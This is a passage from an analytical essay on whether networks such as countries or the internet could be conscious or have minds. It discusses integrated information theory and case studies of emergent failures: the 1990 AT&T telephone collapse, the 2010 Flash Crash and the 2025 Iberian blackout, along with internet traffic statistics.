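Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections in correspondence. Fred Dretske thought that the country's representations depend on the conscious minds of others, as a mercury column measures temperature only because people use it that way. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, whereas the thermometer's users are outside it. Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful, even if not plainly false, to call something so unlike a person conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that we can call a country conscious without assuming that an angry country feels anything like an angry person. He also considers Andy Clark's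 suggestion that consciousness needs fast, precisely synchronised activity of the kind found in brains. He says this may be true of animals on earth, but as a general law it would exclude intelligent aliens who merely think slowly.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country's cleverness comes almost entirely from its people and very little from the way they are connected. This is the most damaging objection to a global mind. Vinge thought it an advantage that the network's units can already think, and it may be one for intelligence. But consciousness may depend on what the connections add, and they can add little if the units do nearly all the thinking. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's visual system also does most of the work of spotting a snake before it passes on the result. His example shows that a conscious animal can depend heavily on clever parts, but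 how much a network's connections contribute is a separate factual question.

François Kammerer replied in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) with what Schwitzgebel calls an anti-nesting principle, a rule against conscious beings inside other conscious beings. Roughly, if a large thing acts as though it were conscious only because its members consciously think about it, it isn't conscious. The principle allows the antheads to be conscious, since no insect thinks about the mammoth, but presumably rules out the United States, since soldiers and officials think about the country.

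Schwitzgebel objects to Kammerer's principle with the example of Leo, who watches video of an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo has never heard of the group. By Wednesday, he has heard of it, and he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want to let it down. On one reading of the principle, the group can no longer see the trench, even though Leo is doing exactly the same work. When he cheers up on Thursday, the group can see the trench again.

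Kammerer's principle would also be less of an obstacle to Kelly's global mind than to a conscious nation. Kelly expects people to be unaware of what the global mind is thinking about. People are also more like the insects in that they rarely think about the whole network when they click on a link or send a message.

Schwitzgebel is not sure what he has shown. His argument may be a reason to believe the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find criteria that exclude it, or a reason to distrust grand theories of consciousness. The second reading seems the safest, and integrated information theory is one attempt to meet that challenge.

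### Measuring how far a whole holds together

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. His measure, Φ, is high when a system has many possible states and its parts constrain one another. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017) repeats his example of a digital camera. The camera's million light sensors can be in a vast number of states, but each responds only to its own part of the scene. The camera therefore takes in a lot of information but integrates none, so its Φ is zero.

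List explains a simple way to calculate Φ, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix the present state of A and choose the state of B at random. Measure, in bits, how uncertain this makes the next state of A. If A ignores B, the answer is zero.
3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two answers.
4. Repeat for every possible division and find the one where the two parts depend least on each other, after dividing by the size of the smaller part. The undivided total from step 3 for that division is Φ.

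Two switches that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits. If the first is fixed and the second is set at random, the first is equally likely to be on or off next, which is 1 bit. The same is true with the switches reversed, which adds the second bit. Two switches that each respond only to themselves have a Φ of 0.

Links can join two such copying pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. Whenever the sending switch is on, a link makes the receiving switch take the opposite of its partner's state. The first link runs from B1 to A1, the second from A1 to B1 and the third from B2 to A2. Each pair is scored on its own with the other held fixed.

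| Links between the pairs | Φ of each pair | Φ of all four switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 3 |

Tononi adds a rule called the exclusion postulate. When one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. With one link, each pair would have a flicker of consciousness and the four together would have none. With three links the four would be conscious and the pairs would not, although each pair still scores 2. (Tononi's full theory uses a more complicated calculation, so these scores only illustrate the rule.)

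The parts of a brain are tightly connected, while the people in a society have fewer links between them and communicate through words, pictures and gestures. According to integrated information theory, a society isn't conscious if every person in it has a higher Φ, the theory's measure of integration, than the society as a whole.

List thinks that groups would score poorly even without the exclusion rule. Large organisations divide into departments whose members mostly deal with one another. A board of directors would still function fairly well if some of its members acted at random. Individuals do most of the information processing in their own heads. He concludes that a typical group has at most a very small amount of consciousness, far less than a mouse. But he thinks a group can be conscious in the sense of being aware of facts and able to act on them, as the FBI may be aware of a suspect.

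The exclusion rule has odd results. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that one more postal vote makes the electorate slightly more integrated than a voter's brain. Under the rule, that vote would make every voter unconscious, although they would go on talking and behaving as before. Kelly predicts that people will be unconscious of what the global mind ponders, but under this rule they would be unconscious of everything if that mind were more integrated than their brains.

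Kramer argues that the rule doesn't follow from the reason Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch give for it, which is that every experience is definite, with exactly the content it has and no more. Several people can watch the same scene and each have a definite experience, so the definiteness of one person's experience doesn't show that nothing else is having an experience. Kramer thinks groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though probably in a way very unlike their members.

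### Φ in work groups, on Wikipedia and on the internet

Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole society, but Engel and Malone estimated versions of it from records of who was active when. They started with 68 groups of four people, who brainstormed, memorised things and solved puzzles, either face to face or by text chat. The researchers combined each group's results statistically into a single performance score. For the face-to-face groups, they noted who was speaking in each fifth of a second and measured how much the pattern at one moment depended on the whole group's pattern two seconds earlier. They chose two seconds because that interval gave the highest average Φ. It is also about how long people take to hear a remark and answer it.

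Groups with higher Φ performed better. The correlation was 0.40 face to face and 0.35 in text chat, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.37 with the two conditions combined, so Φ accounted for about 14% of the differences in performance.

Next, Engel and Malone looked at 999 important Wikipedia articles and the people who edited them in the one to three months before each change in an article's quality rating. Groups that edited better articles generally had higher Φ, but the correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.13 on a rank-based measure. Φ also rises with the number of editors. After Engel and Malone controlled for this and for the number of edits per editor, groups that edited articles with the second-highest grade still had significantly higher Φ than those that edited the lowest-rated articles, but groups that edited the highest-rated articles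 did not.

The internet study used one-minute recordings of traffic on a single high-capacity link in San Jose, taken about six months apart over six years. Each recording included between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines, far too many to calculate Φ for, so Engel and Malone took samples of 100. Φ rose over the period, and growth in the number of machines can't explain the rise because the samples stayed the same size.

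But the result depends on several choices. Φ dropped when the monitoring equipment changed partway through, and the rising line includes a statistical correction for that drop. In two-thirds of cases the calculation at first gave no answer or an impossible one, and the researchers had to discard the machines whose activity varied least until the calculation worked. Φ rose when they chose machines by following the traffic between them, but not when they chose at random. They had expected this, since 100 machines picked at random from hundreds of thousands will seldom exchange traffic with each other.

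Engel and Malone say their results don't prove that groups can be conscious. They note that people generally perform better when they are more conscious, that groups with higher Φ also perform better, and that if the internet is conscious, its level of consciousness should be rising. These observations are equally consistent with groups not being conscious. Their Φ for the small groups depends only on who spoke and when, so it would be the same if everyone had talked nonsense with the same timing. Groups whose members respond to each other probably solve more puzzles simply because they are listening. Engel and Malone suggest that Φ could be a measure of collaboration, and that a simpler measure might predict performance just as well.

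A high Φ indicates experience only if Φ measures experience, and the correlation is not evidence that it does. Even if Tononi's theory is correct, its exclusion rule implies that none of these groups is conscious, because each member's brain almost certainly has a higher Φ than a group of four. Engel and Malone recognize this problem and propose weakening or dropping the rule.

### Doubts about the theory itself

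Some evidence supports the theory. List reports that it can explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, even though it contains more nerve cells than the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's wiring appears to integrate much less information. A magnetic pulse to the cortex of a waking person produces a widespread and complex response, but when consciousness fades, the response becomes either local or uniform.

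However, the pulse experiments measure the complexity of the response, which researchers expect to correlate with Φ. Nobody has measured Φ itself in a human brain. That would require the brain's exact wiring diagram, and Aaronson suspects that even with the diagram, calculating Φ would take impractically long for any large system. The experiments therefore support Tononi's formula less than they support the general idea that consciousness accompanies integrated activity, which several rival theories could also accommodate.

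Aaronson's main objection is that the formula gives absurd answers. He describes a system that repeats one mechanical piece of arithmetic, has no goals and understands nothing, but has a very high Φ, so it would be highly conscious according to the theory. Tononi already accepts some strange results, such as that a single light sensor could have a tiny amount of consciousness. One could reply to Aaronson, as functionalists do to Block, that intuitions about strange systems are poor evidence. But as Schwitzgebel points out, Tononi himself appeals to the apparent absurdity of two people in conversation forming a conscious whole, and it is hard to see why that intuition should count if the one about light sensors doesn't.

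List's conclusion can hold even if Aaronson's objection is right, because it requires only the weaker claim that a system with low Φ can't be very conscious, whatever else consciousness might require. That claim could also be wrong, and List describes the theory as still in its infancy.

### Which kinds of mind this leaves open to a network

Hutchins's example supports the weakest claim, that people and tools can solve a problem together without any one of them doing all the work. A network can certainly be intelligent in that sense. Experiments can test whether it does better than its best member.

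Pettit's argument allows a network to be an agent if it has a shared purpose and a procedure for keeping its judgments consistent. Many companies that operate on the internet meet this condition, but the internet as a whole doesn't seem to. Pettit lists internet chat groups among the networks whose members influence one another without doing anything together. People can post on one website that a bridge is safe and on another that it is about to collapse, and nothing makes the network resolve the contradiction.

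Whether such a network could be conscious is much less settled. If Block is right, the right organisation alone wouldn't make a network of people conscious, though the network could still be clever and pursue goals. Functionalists hold that a network could be conscious if it had the necessary organisation, but somebody would have to show that it did. Under Tononi's exclusion rule, a network with conscious people among its parts is normally not conscious. The rule would allow a network made only of machines to be conscious if no part of it had a higher Φ than the whole, but the network would also need a high Φ.

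Schwitzgebel's argument, the most generous to group consciousness, applies less well to the whole world than to one country. He considers the United States a candidate for consciousness because it does so much as a unit, and he doubts that this is true of humanity as a whole. He is open to counting a country's computers as part of it, so a conscious United States would be a human-machine network.

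## The view that networks escape their designers without thinking

A network doesn't need a mind to surprise the people who built it, or to keep running when they want it to stop. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one reason in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

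He granted that people can perhaps work out how any machine behaves "sooner or later". But machines act faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. A driver can see a wall, know what is about to happen and still hit it, because the car gets there before the driver's foot reaches the brake.

An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand up. The delay can also be much longer than a driver's. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum production, the owner may go bankrupt from making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

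Wiener's argument about speed also applies to machines that are no cleverer than people, and the bottle factory isn't clever at all. He did think that some machines were becoming clever. Programs that played draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. His argument about speed improves on Kelly's claim about understanding by adding that people may be able to understand a network eventually, but not in time to act.

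### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, he developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because of two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways nobody expects. The other is tight coupling, meaning that there is no slack between the parts. Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow as saying that "what happens in one directly affects what happens in the other."

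Lake Peigneur in Louisiana had both properties. An oil rig drilling in the lake, above a mine, let water into the mine. The lake drained in seven hours, and the canal connecting it to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards and formed a 150-foot waterfall. Nobody died. According to *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's book, the people running each part understood none of the connections between the parts and did not communicate adequately.

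Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, although they may be rare. According to Psych Safety's guide to *Normal Accidents*, he distinguished them from ordinary breakdowns by whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. Extra precautions don't necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. Princeton University Press's summary of the book gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

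The theory is hard to test because an "inevitable" accident could happen at any time. If a complex and tightly coupled plant runs for forty years without a serious accident, a supporter can say that the accident is still to come. The theory is more useful for describing how accidents happen than for predicting when they will.

### The Entanglement

Hillis, the computer designer who argued with Dyson about analog computing, thinks that connected computers have made this kind of complexity ordinary. *The Dawn of the Entanglement* (Hillis, 2010) gives the example of a program that needs the time. An operator used to type in the time, the computer then counted the ticks of an internal clock, and the programmer understood the whole process. Now computers get the time from one another over the internet, using a complicated procedure that corrects for delays. Few programmers know how it works, and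 they have little reason to learn because a new version will soon replace it.

A program that sends out delivery trucks needs the time, maps, traffic reports and shops' stock levels, all from other systems that keep changing. Hillis asks readers to imagine the same dependence in airlines, pipelines, hospitals and banks. He calls the result the Entanglement, and writes, "Although we created it, we did not exactly design it." In a book discussed by NPR Illinois (2016), the scientist Samuel Arbesman adopted the word for an era in which technology is too complex for any one person to grasp.

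David Isenberg ran into the same problem inside a single firm, the American telephone company AT&T. His team wanted to make voices sound better by boosting the bass, a conceptually simple change. But Isenberg recalls in *Rise of the Stupid Network* that equipment all over the network had been built on assumptions about what a voice signal looked like, and that modems, fax machines and various strange devices depended on those assumptions. The improvement took about two years of intense effort and was smaller than it could have been. AT&T could not easily change its own network, even though nothing had crashed.

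Hillis only partly shares the view that these networks have no minds. In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, which Long Now republished, he says that companies and governments have "in many senses" goals of their own. This is close to Pettit's view of group agents and may be right, but the delivery truck example doesn't depend on it.

### The telephone collapse of January 1990

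On the afternoon of Monday 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network began to fail, and the company took about nine hours to stabilise it. The network's 114 large computerised switches routed calls around the country. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reports that 65 million of the 148 million calls people dialled that day did not go through. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper, puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million for the nine hours alone.

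The failure was a cascade, meaning that it spread because each affected part upset the next. AT&T described the steps in an official account, which Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, posted to an online telephone forum:

1. A switch in New York developed a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset itself, which was routine, and sent messages asking the connected switches not to send it any calls.
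2. The connected switches recorded that New York was out of service.
3. New York recovered and began sending calls again. The first of these calls was the signal for each connected switch to record that New York was back.
4. Because of a software fault, the processor making this record was vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data, and the processor shut down to reset.
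5. A duplicate processor took over. A second pair of closely spaced calls then shut that one down too, which cut its switch off from the signalling network.
6. When that switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog of calls and did to its neighbours what New York had done to it.

Burke adds the last step and traces the fault to a misplaced "break", a command that makes a computer leave the block of instructions it is working through. If a second call arrived while the processor was busy with the first, the program should have processed the call and prepared the memory for its details. The misplaced command made it skip this preparation and write the details over other data. Other software detected the damage and reset the processor, as its designers had intended.

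Burke says the trigger was a routine test showing that the New York switch was near its load limit, whereas AT&T blamed faulty equipment. AT&T's version is more likely to be right. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, also blamed faulty equipment in trade magazine comments relayed by Neumann (1990) in *Cause of AT&T network failure*.

The fault had been in all 114 switches since mid-December, when AT&T installed an update meant to give them quicker access to a backup signalling network. The update had passed laboratory tests and run without a collapse through the busy Christmas season. There were fewer calls than usual on the day of the collapse, a public holiday, but the failure depended on how closely calls followed one another after a reset.

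An example with invented numbers shows why the timing mattered so much. Suppose a recovering switch sends a neighbour 20 calls a second at random moments, and the neighbour is vulnerable for 4 seconds. Of the 80 calls that arrive, about 14 will come less than a hundredth of a second after the previous one. At 2 calls a second, only 8 calls arrive, and the expected number of these close pairs is about 0.14. A tenth of the traffic therefore produces about a hundredth as many dangerous pairs.

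AT&T's engineers stopped the cascade before they knew about the misplaced command. Their standard procedures had failed, so they worked out what they could from error messages and the signals passing between switches. They suspended signalling on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors, and cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. On Tuesday they put the old program back. Then they searched the new one, found the suspicious instructions and reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

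The network as a whole did something nobody had designed any switch to do. Each switch was supposed to reset for a few seconds and recover, but together they kept knocking one another out for nine hours. It took about a day to explain the failure in outline and less than two weeks to explain it in detail. The first explanation was partly wrong, since Sims reported on the Wednesday that the error was in the original routing program. A company spokesman still couldn't categorically rule out sabotage.

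AT&T repaired the fault, but other companies' networks could fail in much the same way. Time's *Communications Disconnected, Part 2* describes later telephone failures in several American cities, which investigators traced to another manufacturer's signalling software.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The telephone switches were all machines, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 also involved people. American share prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the official report, as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the same report,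 as quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

The 9% rule was presumably meant to prevent the company from swamping the market. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which could raise the trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to own them. If the volume rose to 20,000 this way, the program would sell 1,800 in the next minute.

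Around 2:45 p.m., the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts within seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading. The fall spread from the index contracts to individual shares, and the official report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), counted almost 8,000 affected securities. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

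The final plunge in the index contracts was too fast for anyone to stop by hand. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the index fell 12.75 points in about half a second. A person could barely notice a number changing and press a button in that time. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that prices then recovered. CME Group has an interest in saying so, but slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that month also show the rebound starting at the pause.

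No trader had designed a program to crash the market. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, as instructed, and the high-frequency programs sold contracts their owners didn't want to hold. Regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and a final report after 147, going by the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They also began halting trading in individual shares for five minutes whenever the price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

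Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business found the regulators' explanation unconvincing. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement from Waddell & Reed, which pointed out that its sales were about 1% of the day's trading and that the market normally absorbs orders of that size easily. This is a fair defence of the company, but it doesn't contradict the regulators, who blamed the order's effect on a market already short of buyers. The same program might have had no unusual effect on a calmer day.

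*Because*, an essay on the science website Edge, interprets the same events in the opposite way. It argues that the regulators identified the trigger but didn't explain in detail why it led to a crash, and it calls the crash "the birth cry of a network coming to life". It also compares the crash to Clarke's story about the telephone network. The criticism of the regulators' explanation has some merit, and the gap is a reason to look for more data on the trades, but it isn't evidence that a mind has emerged.

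### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal failed completely, in Europe's most severe blackout for over twenty years. Almost eleven months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel. The panel found no single cause, but it found that the blackout was the first of its kind, because it began with voltage that was too high.

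Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry little power. Operators keep it down partly by using generators and devices called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, energy that flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. But many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed an amount that depended on how much electricity they were producing, regardless of the voltage.

Earlier that day, power on the grid had begun to swing back and forth. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, explains that the Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by following an agreed procedure. This also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the swings, and they had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about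 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high for their equipment. Each one that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. ENTSO-E gives the times below, except the last, which comes from the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
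| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal were completely without grid power |

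The grid went from the first large loss to total blackout in 32 seconds. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) reports that this was too fast for operators to respond. An automatic defence cut off customers to make up for the lost generation, but it is meant for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to push the voltage up.

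The individual generators were mostly protecting themselves, and nobody had designed them to black out two countries. The blackout resulted partly from how the parts interacted and partly from problems with the parts themselves. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs, and that some conventional generators had not controlled voltage as required.

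Operators restored supply in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. On 12 June 2025, well before the final explanation, Spain changed its rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, which they had not been allowed to do before, according to a statement by industry associations in Strategic Energy. The panel recommended further changes and judged that the necessary technology already existed.

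### Explanations without a goal

All three failures were emergent in the ordinary sense. One switch can't jam a national telephone network, and one trading program can't pass a contract back and forth. The emergence was also weak, as far as anyone can tell. The best evidence is that AT&T's engineers reproduced their failure in a laboratory. Investigators couldn't rerun the crash or the blackout as neatly, so they had to reconstruct them from records.

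The investigators explained the failures with a misplaced command, a rule about trading volume and the voltage at which generators disconnect, and none of them had to suppose that the network wanted anything. How the failures ended is also some evidence against a goal, because an agent that wants something usually tries another way when the first is blocked. When AT&T's engineers reduced the signalling traffic, the resets died away, and the network did nothing to keep them going. In 2010, a five-second pause in trading was enough to break the loop.

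These cases support a limited version of Kelly's other two claims. People lost control for nine hours in one case and for less than a minute in another, but they regained it and eventually understood the failures, though much too late to prevent them. Wiener's deadline describes this better than Kelly's unqualified claim that the parts can't understand the whole. It took 147 days to explain the crash of 2010 and 326 to explain the blackout, but three hand-picked cases can't show that explanations are getting slower. Different organisations own different parts of the European grid, and a panel of 49 people is bound to take longer than one company examining its own software.

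A UK government review of financial markets warned that even perfect knowledge of the component systems may not be enough to predict what they will do together. Accident reports can't settle whether such a limit would hold in principle or only in practice, because that is a mathematical question.

### Why failures are a biased sample

Believers in a global mind can object that studying disasters misses networks that run smoothly. A panel of 49 experts investigated one blackout, but if millions of people and programs were smoothly steering trade or public attention in a direction nobody intended, there would be no inquiry. Hillis comes close to describing such a case when he writes that an entangled network of humans and machines now makes many everyday decisions, such as how to route trucks. Hardly anyone asks how those routes were chosen, because the trucks arrive on time.

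Even failures get little attention if they are small. Wired's *Algorithms Take Control of Wall Street* (2011) reports that Apple's shares once fell by nearly 4% in 30 seconds and recovered a few minutes later, and that the causes of such drops are often impossible to find. The official reports therefore cover a few large events that investigators had the money and legal powers to explain.

An explanation of a failure may also leave out a mind that does exist. In an epileptic seizure, nerve cells excite one another until a large part of the brain is firing together. A report on the seizure would describe cells and signals without mentioning the patient's beliefs or plans, much as AT&T's account describes only switches and messages. It would explain the seizure well, but it wouldn't show that the patient can't think.

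This is a good reason not to treat the three investigations as proof that networks have no minds, but it is no reason to think that they do, since a market or a grid may run smoothly without one. We know that epileptic patients have minds because of what they say and do between seizures. Comparable evidence about a network would have to come from its normal operation, for example if it kept reaching the same result by new routes after people had blocked the old ones, without anyone having programmed it to do so. Even that evidence would need careful handling, because engineers build this ability into the internet when they program its routers to send data around a broken cable.

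## What patterns in traffic and wiring can show

In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly looks for signs of autonomy in internet traffic. He notes that telephone calls used to follow a simple random pattern, whereas data traffic varies wildly at every scale. He writes that this change "may be evidence for an elevated degree of autonomy", although he doesn't think it supports strong conclusions yet. He also suggests that some malformed packets of unknown origin could be signals that the network created by itself.

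Both suggestions depend on what else could cause the pattern. If ordinary downloads would produce the same bursts anyway, the bursts are not evidence for or against the network governing itself.

### Random calls and bursty data

Telephone engineers used to model calls as Poisson traffic, in which each call arrives independently of the others and the average rate stays the same. If packets arrived this way at an average of 100 a second, the count in any one second would typically differ from the average by about 10, or 10%. Over 100 seconds, the total would typically differ from the expected 10,000 by about 100, or 1%. Poisson traffic therefore gets smoother when averaged over longer periods, which makes it easy to plan for.

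Data traffic turned out to be different. In *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)*, Leland, Taqqu and colleagues (1994) analysed hundreds of millions of packets recorded at the telephone research company Bellcore between 1989 and 1992. They plotted 27 hours of this traffic as the number of packets in every 100 seconds. Then they replotted a randomly chosen part of the graph at ten times the resolution, and repeated this until each point covered a hundredth of a second. The five graphs looked much the same, except that the first hinted at a daily cycle. Each burst consisted of shorter bursts with quieter gaps between them. Artificial Poisson traffic with the same average rate became featureless noise once they averaged it over a few hundred milliseconds.

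Traffic is self-similar if it looks statistically the same at every time scale. The Hurst parameter, H, measures how self-similar it is. H is 0.5 for independent traffic and approaches 1 as bursts persist over longer periods. At Bellcore, H was between about 0.85 and 0.95 during normal working hours.

H determines how much averaging smooths traffic. When we average self-similar traffic over *m* time slots, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls in proportion to *m*^−β, where β = 2 − 2H. β is 1 for independent traffic, but only 0.2 for traffic with an H of 0.9.

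| Time slots averaged | Variance left if traffic is independent | Variance left if H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 16% |

If each slot lasts a hundredth of a second, one second of averaging cuts the variance of independent traffic to 1%. With an H of 0.9, the same reduction would take ten billion slots, or more than three years. (Real traffic wouldn't keep to the formula for that long, because it also follows people's daily habits and grows over time.)

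### Where the bursts come from

Kelly cites Reginald Smith for the change in traffic. Smith's *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008) reviews three explanations for self-similarity and reports that only one has support from real traffic. According to this explanation, internet traffic combines the output of many sources that switch on and off. A source is on while it transfers a file and off while, for example, somebody reads the page. The lengths of these periods are heavy-tailed, which means that very long ones are rare but still much more common than for telephone calls.

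Suppose telephone calls and file transfers both last three minutes on average. If the calls follow the usual exponential pattern, about one in 22,000 will last over half an hour. If the transfers are heavy-tailed, the chance of one lasting longer than a time *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α. With an α of 1.2, about one transfer in 136 will last over half an hour. Smith cites studies of web traffic that put α for file sizes at about 1.2.

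The value of H follows from α in four steps, as long as α is between 1 and 2:

1. The chance that a transfer lasts longer than *x* falls as *x*^−1.2.
2. Someone who looks at the network at a random moment is more likely to catch a long transfer than a short one, because long transfers take up more of the time. So the chance that a transfer already in progress will continue for at least another *x* falls more slowly, as *x*^−0.2. In general the exponent is α − 1.
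3. A transfer that is still running adds to the traffic at both moments. The correlation between the traffic now and the traffic after a time *x* therefore also falls as *x*^−0.2, so β = α − 1.
4. Since H = 1 − β/2, it follows that H = (3 − α)/2. If α is 1.2, H is 0.9.

If the on and off periods have different exponents, the smaller one determines H. Researchers still disagree about whether file sizes follow this kind of curve or one that only resembles it, but they agree that very large files are fairly common. The studies Smith cites also found that H fell when very large files were rarer, as the formula predicts.

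The sources in this derivation don't respond to one another. A thousand strangers could download files from a thousand separate computers, and their combined traffic would still be self-similar. Most systems limit packets to about 1,500 bytes, although Kelly describes the pattern as a mix of "very large and very small packets". The files people choose to download vary far more in size than the packets do.

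The Bellcore recordings are also hard to reconcile with Kelly's interpretation. The earliest came from a single laboratory's network, where 121 machines sent traffic during the 27 hours and less than 5% of the traffic left the laboratory. If self-similar traffic is a sign of autonomy, this small office network was already somewhat autonomous in 1989. Leland and colleagues also thought that machine-generated traffic between routers in quiet hours was much smoother than the traffic of a few researchers working late, so the network seems to have been least bursty when people weren't using it.

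Kelly's second argument is that researchers have detected "strange attractors" and other signs of feedback in the traffic. The traffic certainly involves feedback, because most of it uses a set of rules called TCP, under which a computer slows down when its packets get lost and then gradually speeds up again. But the strange attractors appeared in simulations of TCP. Other researchers calculated that TCP could produce self-similar bursts only over periods up to about 1,024 times as long as a packet takes to go out and come back. If the round trip takes a tenth of a second, that is less than two minutes, whereas the Bellcore pattern extended over hours. The researchers who ran the simulations later conceded that TCP might not be the original cause of the pattern, although it might spread it from one part of the network to another.

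So we should expect self-similar traffic whether or not the internet has a mind, and finding it is not evidence either way. Kelly predicted that we would see more of it within a decade if he was right, but an increase would not be evidence either, since people sharing more large videos would have the same effect. The pattern is more relevant to control. Engineers can't rely on traffic from many sources to even out, and although they understood quite well where the bursts came from, Smith says there was still no easy way to manage them.

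### Packets nobody could explain

Kelly's malformed packets come from a 2002 study of about 300 million packets. He says about 5% of the malformed ones had unknown origins, "neither malicious origins nor bugs", and suggests that such a packet could be "an emergent signal". He doesn't name the study, but his figures match a master's thesis by Bykova (2002), *Statistical Analysis of Malformed Packets and their Origins in the Modern Internet*.

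Bykova checked whether packets at Ohio University followed the internet's rules. She examined only the headers, which carry addresses and other control information. Her sample included about 248 million packets from the university's main link, and 62,287 of them, or about one in 4,000, were malformed.

| Probable cause | Packets | Share of malformed packets |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 47,234 | 75.8% |
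| Wrong settings | 11,096 | 17.8% |
| Unknown | 3,115 | 5.0% |
| Legal after all | 451 | 0.7% |
| Badly written software | 372 | 0.6% |
| Malicious user | 18 | under 0.1% |
| Reply to an attack elsewhere | 1 | under 0.1% |

About one in 80,000 packets on the link was unknown. Bykova used "unknown" for packets that might have come from an attacker or from some other source, and classed packets as malicious only if she was fairly certain. Kelly misdescribes the unknown packets by ruling out attackers, who are among the most likely senders.

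Any study that sorts things by cause will leave some unexplained. If the police solve 95% of a town's burglaries, the other 5% aren't evidence of a new kind of burglar. The unknown packets would be more interesting if the same odd packet kept appearing at unconnected sites, the same change in traffic always followed, and the packets stopped once the change was complete. Kelly reports nothing like this, and Bykova wasn't looking for it.

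### Hubs in the wiring

The internet's wiring seemed to offer a closer comparison with the brain. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that as many networks grow, new members are more likely to link to members that already have many links. A computer with ten links, for example, is ten times as likely to get the next one as a computer with one link. A network that grows this way becomes scale-free, meaning its members have no typical number of links. Most have only a few, but some become enormous hubs. In their model, members with 20 links are about an eighth as common as members with 10.

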